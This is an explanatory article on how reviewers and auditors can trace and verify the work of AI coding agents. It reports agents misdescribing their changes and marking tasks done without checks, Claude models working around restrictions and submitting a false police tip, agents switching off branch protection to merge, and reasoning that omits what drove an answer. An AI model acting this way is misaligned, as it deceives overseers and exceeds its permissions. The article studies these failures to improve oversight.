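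The actual trigger for a code change can also be a bad reason to make it. Alssadi and colleagues report that some of the generated tests had the wrong expected answer. In another example, the model replaced a Python function because of a security rule it had introduced itself. An auditor who followed the link from that change would find a test result, but no person had asked for the rule.

### Who wrote it and why

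All these tools track attribution, meaning who or what wrote a line, and snapshots taken right before and after an edit are good evidence of that. Software can save the intent behind a line, meaning the reason somebody wanted it, only if somebody expressed it. If Mara had typed just "reject orders above 100 units", a reviewer couldn't learn about the warehouse from any of the tools.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines intent debt as "the absence or erosion of explicit rationale, goals, and constraints" that should guide a system's development. Programmers have long used "technical debt" for messy code that makes later changes expensive. Storey adds cognitive debt, a team's loss of shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, which comes from documents the team never wrote or didn't keep up to date. She describes a team of students whose progress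 stalled in the eighth week of a course. They first blamed messy code, but nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they hadn't written the reasons down.

One of the three kinds of debt can fall while another rises. An agent may tidy up the code and reduce technical debt while nobody records what the code is for. Storey argues that teams should record intent when they make a decision, because they may not be able to recover it later. A saved conversation helps because it was written at that moment. Git AI's developers counted 6,314 prompts behind their own project, many of which presumably contain requirements that exist nowhere else.

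Git AI also lets developers question an agent that has read the old conversation. In its published example, this agent explains that a developer had asked for usage data to be sent without delaying the program's exit. An agent with only the code describes how the files fit together, but not why the code was written that way. Git AI's developers chose the example, but it shows the kind of information code alone can lack. The answer is still a model's reading of the conversation, so for an important decision the reviewer should check the original messages.

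Tracybot can turn a Tasklet into a decision record, a short document on what a team decided and which options it rejected. It fills in the prompts, the options and the choice, but leaves the reasons and consequences for the developer to write. That division seems right, because a program would often have to invent the reasons. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) takes a similar approach with a tool for building guided paths through user needs, decisions, code and tests. AI suggests stops and looks for outdated ones, while people decide what matters and check the connections.

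### Objections from users

Participants in the Tracybot study worried that years of saved prompts would make large repositories slow to copy, especially for automated tests that start from a fresh copy each time. Git AI keeps conversations outside Git and stores only pointers to them in its notes. Even so, some users' notes never reached the shared copy in repositories with about 1,000 commits an hour, so Git AI now offers a separate server for notes. Git AI's version for individuals keeps conversations on the developer's computer, so a colleague who opens the code can see that an agent wrote a line but can't read the instruction behind it.

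Some participants also feared that managers would use the records to monitor developers, who might then hide their use of AI. This fear is reasonable, because companies already sell such monitoring. Cursor promotes Cursor Blame partly as a way to track AI use across a team, and Git AI offers team leads dashboards with usage patterns and live activity. On Git AI's platform, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript. This protects developers, but it means a reviewer who wants to know why a line exists can't see the original wording.

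The third objection was that labelling each line as either human or AI is too simple for code that both have edited. Participants wanted to see the layers of authorship. Agent Trace has a "mixed" label for such code, but it doesn't show who contributed what. Percentages can also be misleading. In the forum thread *Cursor 2.4*, a user reported getting credit for 30% of a pull request that the agent had written entirely, with an empty conversation summary. This is only one complaint, but a reviewer who used the label to decide which lines to read closely could have skipped 30% of the agent's work.

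Tracybot keeps earlier Tasklets for a line, which gives reviewers some of the history they asked for, but edits made by hand are less well documented. If Mara later changes the limit from 100 to 200 by hand, the reviewer can still open the conversation about the warehouse, but there is no prompt behind her edit. Unless she explains the change in the commit message or elsewhere, the old limit will be better documented than the one the shop now uses.

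## What an agent says it did and what the record shows

Much of what a reviewer reads about an agent's work comes from the agent itself, including the pull request's description, the ticked items on its to-do list and the reasons it gives in the conversation. These are all claims, whereas evidence is a record that something other than the agent made, such as the diff that the version-control system computes or the result of a test run.

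### Descriptions and diffs

The description is usually the first claim a reviewer sees, and she can check it against the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the two for 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

*s = 0.3·a + 0.4·b + 0.3·c*

Here *a* measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change, *b* whether the change touches the kinds of file the description mentions, and *c* whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a clear mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored that low.

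Suppose the shop's agent writes "Reject orders above 100 units and add a test" but never adds the test. If *b* is 0 and the other two parts are 1, the score is 0.6, just low enough to flag. Suppose instead that the agent adds the test but also shortens the payment timeout without mentioning it. All three parts could still be 1, because *b* covers only the files that the description mentions.

Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to test the score. About three-quarters of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches (precision 0.742), and it found just over half of the real mismatches (recall 0.548). These figures work out to 42 mismatches in the sample, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19. They don't carry over exactly to the full set, because the sample had a larger share of low-scoring pull requests and the researchers used labelled data to choose the threshold.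 But 19 of the 569 pull requests that passed were mismatches, so the true share in the full set could well be higher than 1.7%.

They also sorted 432 partial and complete mismatches by type. In 45.4% the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished text. The unmentioned timeout would belong to the second type. The score flagged 8.7% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests and 0.4% of Devin's. Claims of changes that the agent hadn't made accounted for 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, while Cursor's descriptions more often left something out.

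Some of the missing changes may be unfinished work rather than false reports. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". They also found that projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, a difference that remained after they controlled for the amount of code changed, the task and the agent. They connect the difference with reviewers' trust, but unfinished work may also contribute, because a project has little reason to merge a half-finished change, whatever its description.

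A second study of the same public dataset is more favourable to the agents. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They used language models to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the two lists were. With one of these models, the median similarity was 0.938 for agents and 0.935 for people. They concluded that agents' descriptions fit their edits at least as well as people's do.

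This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. The study covers only merged pull requests, and projects reject most of the clear mismatches. Similarity also mostly reflects whether two texts share a topic. For the code `> 100`, the wrong description "Reject orders of 100 units or more" would probably score almost as well as the correct one. When Gong and colleagues used a different model of this kind to detect mismatches, it flagged 60% of all the pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were right. Ogenrwot and Businge also report no scores for descriptions paired with unrelated diffs, so it is hard to know how good 0.938 is. A reviewer can expect most descriptions to be about the right change, but neither study shows that they mention everything in it.

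### Matching "done" to a check

An agent's claim that it has finished is harder to test, because a diff shows what the agent changed but not whether it checked the result. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, looked for such checks in 45 sessions with Copilot's agent from Khan's workstation at work between April and October 2026. They divided each session into episodes, running from one human prompt to the next, and 893 episodes changed code.

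Their system, Soei, matches a claim to evidence in a few steps:

1. It finds the last successful edit in the episode.
2. It looks for a later check, such as running a test, building the program, running the edited script or opening the edited page in a browser.
3. If there is no such check, it labels the work unverified.
4. If a check failed, the design calls for the label "contested". Otherwise the work is verified.

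For an item on the agent's to-do list, the check has to come after the edit and before the agent marks the item complete. A log for the shop might contain:

```
14:02  edit orders.py    add the check for more than 100 units
14:03  run tests         passed
14:05  edit orders.py    change > to >=
14:06  to-do list        "limit order size" completed
```

The tests ran before the last edit, so there is no proof for the completed to-do item. If the agent ran them again at 14:08, the episode as a whole would become verified, which means only that a check ran after the last edit. The to-do item would still be unverified. The test for 101 units would pass both times even though the limit is wrong.

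Soei labelled 25.1% of the code-changing episodes unverified. Khan then inspected samples of 30 episodes and agreed with 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones. Correcting for both kinds of error gives:

*0.251 · 0.833 + 0.749 · 0.033 ≈ 0.234*

The first term is the share that Soei correctly called unverified, and the second is the share that it wrongly called verified. The corrected estimate is 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. Of the 322 to-do items that the agent completed after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edits and completion. Khan and Kumar K S didn't correct the 57.8% figure.

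Both results depend on what counts as a check. An early version of the rules put the share of unverified episodes at 42.1% because it missed some of the agent's usual ways of checking, such as importing a module to see whether it loads. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of all checks, while running the changed program made up 40.3%.

The sample also covers only one developer and one product, and one of the system's designers did the audit. The paper calls the audits blind, but each sample contained only episodes with the same label, so Khan probably knew which label he was checking. Another auditor might have labeled some episodes differently. Two other problems affect the estimate in opposite directions. Soei has no record of tests that the developer ran outside the agent, which makes the work look less thoroughly checked than it was. And the prototype records that a check ran but not whether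 it passed, so even a failed test counts as proof. The study is good evidence that unchecked work was common in one person's sessions, but it doesn't establish a rate for coding agents in general.

The logs also contained edits that were requested but not confirmed. The agent requests an edit by calling a tool, and the log normally has one record for the start of the call and another for its completion. For 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%), the second record reported a failure or was missing. Khan and Kumar K S don't trace the causes. A program that reads only the first record would show all 40 as real changes, so Soei waits for the second. If the second is missing, the tool could still have changed the file before the session broke off, so the reviewer would have to check the file.

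### Protecting the log

A log is poor evidence if the person it concerns can quietly edit it. Soei's log therefore uses a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. With *eᵢ* for entry *i* and *H* for the hash function:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ followed by eᵢ)*

Suppose entry 2 records that the agent marked the order limit complete, and someone deletes the word "not" from a note in it. The entry's hash no longer matches the stored hash *h₂*. If they replace *h₂* too, *h₃* no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old *h₂*. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later hash in the log. The chain would then be consistent again, so the reviewer also needs a copy of the final hash stored where that person can't change it.

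Khan and Kumar K S altered one entry in the middle of a log with 42,398 events, and the program detected it. Checking the whole chain took about a third of a second. A single altered entry is the easiest case, though, and no chain can reveal an event that the software failed to record. Even this protection seems rare. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared.

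Keeping a full log creates a privacy risk. In 16 of the 45 sessions, Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or other credentials, in a total of 1,326 records. Only 44 of these were human prompts. The rest were the agent's messages and the commands and other input it passed to tools, which suggests that an agent can spread a secret much further than the person who first typed it. The 208 strong matches with known token formats came from just five different tokens.

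Soei avoids storing secrets by leaving out the content of messages, commands and files. It keeps the type and time of each event and a hash in place of each file path, and a search of the log found no credentials. A reviewer with only this log can see that a test ran after the last edit, but not what it tested. To find that out, she needs the original transcript, which either still contains the secrets or has redactions she has to trust.

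### What influenced an action and what supports it

The order of events can also mislead reviewers about which work belongs together. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read a file that the other had changed. A rule that linked consecutive sessions no more than ten minutes apart found only six of these pairs. Typically, almost nine days passed between one session writing a file and another reading it. A provenance graph records such connections explicitly.

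Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend W3C's PROV model to AI agents. They treat each tool run and each call to a language model as an activity, and prompts, responses and decisions as data that these activities use or produce. Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of a part, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings, and a program scores them. An agent then asks GPT-4o which setting to use. For layer 12, the main links would be:

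| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| tool run 12 | used | predictions and scores for layer 12 |
| model call 12 | used | prompt 12 |
| response 12 | was generated by | model call 12 |
| tool run 12 | was informed by | model call 12 |
| decision 12 | was generated by | tool run 12 |
| decision 12 | was attributed to | the analysis agent |

Each layer's decision becomes part of the information for the next. If layer 13 comes out badly, an engineer can follow the links back to the decision for layer 12, then to the prompt and the sensor data behind it. She can also follow them forwards from a bad sensor reading to every later decision that might depend on it. Software around the agent records these links while the tools run, so they don't rely on the agent's own account. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection from the sensors to the simulation was still under development.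 Souza and colleagues showed that people could query the graph of links, but didn't measure how often it led them to the cause of a fault.

The graph shows that the scores were available when the agent chose a setting, but not whether they determined or justified the choice. Wang and colleagues treat these as separate relations, because a false statement in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

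Suppose the shop's agent had read an old page in the company's handbook that recommends a 10-second payment timeout, and then changed the setting. The reviewer could ask three things about the page:

| Question | How she could find out |
|---|---|
| Did the agent read it before the edit? | Look at the log of tool calls |
| Would the agent have kept 30 seconds without it? | Remove the page and run the agent again, several times |
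| Does it justify 10 seconds? | Read it and find out whether the rule still applies |

The page may have influenced the edit without supporting it, for instance if the company dropped the rule years ago. A current contract with the payment service might support a 10-second limit but have had no influence, because the agent never opened it. The record shows which sources the agent opened, but finding out whether a source influenced the edit requires an experiment, and deciding whether it supports the edit requires judgement.

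Wang and colleagues also distinguish links by how they were made. The software running the agent can record a link directly, a person or model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it, for example by citing a source. They consider declared links the weakest. A single accuracy figure for a graph that mixes all three would not show which links deserve checking. Git AI's link from a line to the tool call that produced it is recorded, while Tracybot's rule that up to five earlier prompts were planning is an inference.

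### Reasons that the model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Wang and colleagues class this reasoning as a declaration, though it can look like a direct record of why an agent changed the timeout. The model produces the reasoning as text, just as it produces the answer, and may leave out something that affected the answer or mention something that didn't.

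Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning reports what influenced its answer by adding a possible influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that reasoning can read like a full explanation and still omit the deciding factor.

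Other evidence is more encouraging about difficult tasks. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR gave models hints too complicated to use without working through them in writing. When the models used these hints, their reasoning almost always showed it. A reviewer might therefore learn a good deal from the written reasoning behind a complicated change. Changing 30 to 10 takes no working, so a missing reason or a plausible one is weak evidence. The test with the handbook page removed would be more informative.

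### A false tip to the police

In a code base, a reviewer can compare the agent's account with a diff. There is no diff for a form that an agent sends to somebody else's website. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on cases in which Claude models had acted on real websites in ways the company hadn't intended. It describes four kinds of behaviour:

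- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

The best-known case belongs to the second group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report, Claude Haiku 4.5 was tasked with "generating and performing example tasks on randomly ...". It reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a form for tips, and on 18 July it submitted a message that included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had seen nothing, and the page didn't contain a description of the killer.

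Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal details and anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions left the model to judge whether a false tip was destructive. A software-enforced list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have blocked the form submission without relying on the model's judgement.

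Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". By these dates, most of the delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A more complete log would not have shortened that delay, because the tip was already recorded. A person or program needed to check the log for form submissions while the information was still useful.

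Anthropic couldn't tell from its logs what happened to the tip after the model sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police searched their own records and found the message, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. This gave outsiders a second source for part of the story. For most of the other cases they have only Anthropic's account, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details. It says the organisations asked it to, and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is understandable, but it prevents readers from checking the report's statement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

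Even a deliberate search of the logs can miss incidents. Earlier in the year, Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations, because a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, Anthropic explains that it first searched about 141,000 transcripts from runs that it believed could have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of runs that also turned out to have access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

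Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The police tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published that result. Anthropic considers the tip and the other October cases much less severe than the break-ins, so the result may still be correct. But a search for serious break-ins could miss false statements to the police in the same logs.

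Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny.

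## Who made the decision to accept a change

Even a complete log of an agent's work may not show whether a person decided to accept the result. That decision requires authority, the right to accept a change on the company's behalf, which is separate from who wrote the change and which account approved it. In the web shop, the agent wrote the 10-second payment timeout and the approval might come from Mara's GitHub account, but only the people who run payments have the authority to decide how long the shop waits for a payment. Mara may not have seen the change if an agent with access to her account submitted the approval.

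When somebody approves a pull request, GitHub records an account, a revision, a state and a time. Manji (2026) points out in *Who Approved This?* that companies rely on such records to show that somebody other than the author checked the change. The records can show this only if nobody but the account's owner can use it to approve changes. Manji, the technical lead of the London startup Bashi AI, used the company's own records to find out how often that assumption was safe.

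### Agents using the lead's account

Bashi AI is building a platform that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. Its engineering team is Manji and two software engineers, who all use coding agents. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. The agents used Manji's GitHub account because none had its own.

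The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit mark, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, and the other 428 came from his account without such a mark. Transcripts were available for 342 of the unmarked pull requests and showed that an agent session had opened 330 of those 342.

From 3 October, GitHub consistently enforced a review rule on the main branch. Every change needed an approval from an account other than the author's and a pass on a required test. Leaving out routine updates by a bot, the team made 263 merges into main under this rule, and all of them satisfied it:

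| Valid approval from | Pull request opened by | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| an engineer's account | Manji's account | 185 |
| an engineer's account | the other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | an engineer's account, marked as agent work | 57 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | an engineer's account, unmarked | 14 |

For 71 merges (27%), the only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. An agent had also worked on the change itself in at least 57 of them. In GitHub's record, these merges look the same as ones where one colleague checked another's work.

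The agents weren't breaking any rules by doing this. Manji sometimes made the decision himself and had a session pass it on, and sometimes told a session to review the change critically and decide. He didn't record which approvals were which. The transcripts contain the agent's review but can't show whether he read the change too. He therefore describes the 71 as approvals "whose decider cannot be established", not as missing human decisions. Nor can we assume that people closely read the other 192, because one engineer also used review agents and Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

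### Checking the rule against the records

Manji didn't take GitHub's enforcement on trust. He retrieved the approvals and test runs for every pull request and worked out for himself whether each merge satisfied the rule. Write *h* for the last commit in the pull request and *t* for the time of the merge:

*approved = an account other than the author's approved h before t*

*checked = the latest run of the required test on h that started before t also passed before t*

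*the rule holds = approved and checked*

An approval doesn't count if GitHub has dismissed it or if the same reviewer has since submitted a different verdict. Manji fetched every run of the test, so a later pass couldn't hide an earlier failure. The whole check took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough for a team to repeat it on a schedule.

He walks through one fairly typical change, a pull request with 922 changed lines that an engineer's account had opened. Calling its last commit A before the merge script updated it and B afterwards, the steps were:

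| Step | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| The required test passes on A | none in the end, because A is not the final revision |
| The merge script brings the branch up to date, which creates B | B now needs its own approval and test |
| The other engineer's account approves B | *approved* is true |
| The required test passes on B | *checked* is true |
| Manji's account merges the change 0.7 minutes later | the rule holds |

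The approval has to name B because otherwise the author, or an agent, could add anything after the review. On protected branches, GitHub dismisses an approval when the last commit changes. Between 28 September and 16 October it dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests. In 29 cases the new commit only brought in recent changes from main, and in 26 it added new work. The other 51 approvals were for commits that disappeared when somebody rewrote the branch's history. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before the merge. One engineer said this took "close to zero effort" when the diff hadn't changed. A fresh approval is therefore good evidence of which revision somebody approved, but only weak evidence that anyone reviewed the changes again.

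### Where the evidence was missing

In the first ten weeks, only 103 of 391 merges followed the rule, mainly because administrators could still merge without an approval. From 28 September to 2 October, 41 of 59 did. For most of the 18 exceptions, agents switched GitHub's enforcement off just before the merge and on again right after it, mostly under an emergency procedure that the team had recorded. Fourteen of the 18 received an approval afterwards, and the other four never did. Four of the 18 were also merged without a passing test, because the merge script checked a summary status instead of the required test and logged them as passing.

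After 3 October the only exceptions were on working branches, which the rule didn't cover. On 14 October an agent merged a chain of seven pull requests into one another in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the last commit of the next pull request, so the agent merged six of them with approvals of older revisions, before their tests had started. The tests passed later, and the combined change got a new approval and a new test before it reached main. Manji considers this a reasonable way to combine changes. However, the agent planned and carried out all seven merges, and GitHub's history lists them under his name.

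Written instructions did little to limit what the agents could do. In August, an agent that Manji had told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests. Between 21 September and 8 October, he wrote 45 corrections into files for later sessions to read. A mechanism fully enforced 3 of them and partly enforced 7, while the other 35 were only text. He classified them with a model's help but without a second person, so the exact split is uncertain. The larger problem was that his account could also change the review rule. Every change to the protection settings that he found in the transcripts came from an agent session.

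### Recording who decided

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and reserving approval for people. Separate accounts alone don't reserve approval for people, because on GitHub an account with permission to open a pull request can also review one. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of how coding tools document responsibility, quotes GitHub's statement that its Copilot cloud agent "cannot approve or merge a pull request". But GitHub also has a Copilot reviewer, and since September its approvals can count toward the number a pull request requires. A team that wants a person to decide has to exclude agents' approvals in the rule that sets that number.

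One way to require a person's approval is a code-owners file, which lists who must approve changes to particular files. If it lists only people, agents can still comment and review, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. The shop could also use the file to match approvals to authority, for example by assigning `settings.toml` to the people who run payments. Mara's approval would then be enough for the order limit but not for the timeout.

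Manji would also have the team log which session submitted each action and who decided on it. If the agent can write that log entry, the entry is only another claim by the agent. The decision has to come through a channel no agent can use, such as an account whose password and access tokens agents can't access. For the same reason, only people should be able to change the protection settings.

Most of these proposals are untested. The team had fixed the merge script, but three days after the study ended, the team's agents were still working through Manji's account. The study covers one company, one repository and three people, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji was studying his own account, chose which incidents to record, and managed the two engineers he surveyed. The central count is more reliable than these limits might suggest, because it comes from GitHub's records and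 saved transcripts and isn't favorable to him. Readers can't use it to estimate how common such approvals are elsewhere.

### What a SOC 2 auditor looks for

Manji did the study because Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data. The criterion for changes, CC8.1, requires that a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives, as quoted in Kirkpatrick's *SOC 2 Academy* (2019). A more detailed point, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, is that the company should have a process for approving changes before implementing them.

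The criterion doesn't require review by two people. Bashi AI chose approvals by a second account as its evidence, so whether that evidence is good enough depends on what the company tells the auditor those approvals mean. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached customers. Manji expects an auditor to sample from these and assume that he approved them himself. He plans to disclose that agents submitted the approvals. He also expects an auditor to treat a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from a merge that nobody approved. No auditor has yet assessed any of this.

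### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight, but they apply to AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. One group consists of systems for sensitive uses listed in the law's Annex III. The other consists of AI in products that already have EU safety rules, which Annex I lists. The main requirements are:

| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
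| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it |
| 26 | The organisation using it must assign oversight to suitable people and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by this October, according to the version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025)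 updated that month.

A coding agent that edits a web shop would not normally be high-risk. Bashi AI's platform might be, depending on who the borrowers are. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, classes a system that scores a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or mortgage as high-risk. The category doesn't cover scoring companies. Even if the platform is high-risk, the three articles concern logs and oversight of the platform in use, so a log can satisfy Article 12 without showing who approved the platform's code.

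The Act comes closest to requiring a record of who decided in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text of the law, requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm an identification separately before the organisation acts on it, except in police, migration and border work where the law considers this disproportionate. *Article 12* requires the system to be able to log which people took part. A log that contained only account names would have the same weakness as Bashi AI's approvals if an agent could use those accounts.

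For other high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but doesn't specify how to prove it. An article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP argues that an organisational chart is not enough and that the evidence should include a named reviewer and what that person may decide. This is a sensible interpretation of the requirement. A company that relied on agent transcripts as Manji did would also need to keep them longer to meet the six-month minimum for logs, since Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

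### "I read every line" or "I accept this change"

An approval often doesn't mean that the reviewer read every line, even though someone who skipped `settings.toml` would miss the shorter timeout. When Manji asked the two engineers whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests, they answered 3 and 4 out of 5. The one who answered 3 has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides. If the company told an auditor that each approval meant a complete reading, it would be giving the auditor false evidence. Reading every line also doesn't give the reader authority to accept a change, since a contractor could do it without being entitled to accept anything.

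WaTech (2023), Washington State's technology agency, makes the approver responsible for deciding whether a change is fit to go ahead "by examining the evidence in the change request". The examination matters because a person can accept a change without looking at anything, and the approval would then show who was responsible but not whether the code was sound.

An approval should therefore assert acceptance, and the reviewer should add what she examined and what she left to others. For the shop, Mara might write:

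```
I accept commit 4b7d... for the order limit.
Read myself:    orders.py, test_orders.py
Left to agents: comparison with the rest of the shop's code
Not accepted:   the payment timeout
```

Mara shouldn't submit this as an approval, though, because GitHub would count it as acceptance of the whole pull request, including the timeout. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition" each. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account although neither precondition had been met. Mara would have to request changes instead, and approve only after the agent has removed the timeout or somebody from payments has accepted it.

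## What reviewers do with the extra information

Stored prompts, provenance graphs and full trajectories give a reviewer more to examine in the same amount of time. They improve a review only if they contain what she needs and she looks at them.

### What reviewers ask for

In 2018, before coding agents, Luca Pascarella and four colleagues studied what information reviewers need. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites their study for the point that a thorough review often depends on knowing the context of the code and understanding it correctly. A reviewer could usually get both by asking the colleague who wrote the change.

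With an agent's change, there may be no such colleague. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of these, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. When asked what evidence would be enough to approve a change, 55.2% chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves if AI wrote it, and 28.5% if a person did. Their *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, apparently based on the same survey, lists what makes an AI-written change worth reviewing: a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, checks beyond the automatic ones, a contributor who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code after it is merged.

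A trajectory contains some of this, including the request, the tests the agent ran and sometimes its reasons. It can't provide an owner for the code, and the reviewer still has to reason for herself about an order for exactly 100 units. Surveys also record only what people say they do, which can differ from what they actually do.

### An eye-tracking experiment

Khojah and colleagues used an eye tracker to observe 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, a comment marked one or two passages as AI-generated and gave the prompt, although people had written all the code. The researchers rotated the labels, so some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one.

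The researchers measured how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between stops. Short jumps suggest close reading rather than skimming. The label added about 15 seconds of viewing time, or 60%, on a 25-line passage and about 5 seconds, or 33%, on six lines with nested conditions. It made little difference on very short passages. The jumps stayed about the same length, so the researchers concluded that participants spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. Jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, though, because somebody who carefully reads a passage twice makes jumps of the same length as somebody who reads it once.

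The experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped. The researchers planted faults in all four files to make the task realistic, but they didn't measure how many anyone found.

Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. Seven used it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for, and two did both. Checking the code against the prompt seems better suited to finding the web shop's possible mistakes. A reviewer who compares "reject orders above 100 units" with the code may notice `>=`, and will find nothing in the prompt about a payment timeout. If she reads the prompt only to learn that the code limits orders, she may never make the comparison.

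The prompt also makes the main result harder to interpret. Khojah and colleagues attribute the extra viewing time to the belief that an AI had written the code. But only the labelled passages came with a prompt, so reviewers may have spent some of that time comparing the prompt with the code.

Other experiments with labels have had mixed results, as Rahman and colleagues summarise them. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written. In another, with 28 students, those who were told that a language model had written the code did more of certain kinds of checking and made better repairs by some measures. The largest, with 385 developers, found no clear effect of the label on whether they accepted a revision, though they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A label alone is therefore unlikely to make much difference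 to a reviewer's decision.

### Looking up one step

People can understand a trajectory much better if a tool organises it. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws an agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real runs, five with the diagram and five with the agent's ordinary log. With the diagram, they got 95% right instead of 76% and took an average of 44 seconds instead of 100. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it, but not whether the resulting code was acceptable.

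Eight experienced users also tried VibeTrace on longer tasks. They typically started from the conversation, used an overview to find the relevant part of the run, and opened the details only for that part. They were trying to answer a particular question and didn't need to reconstruct the whole run.

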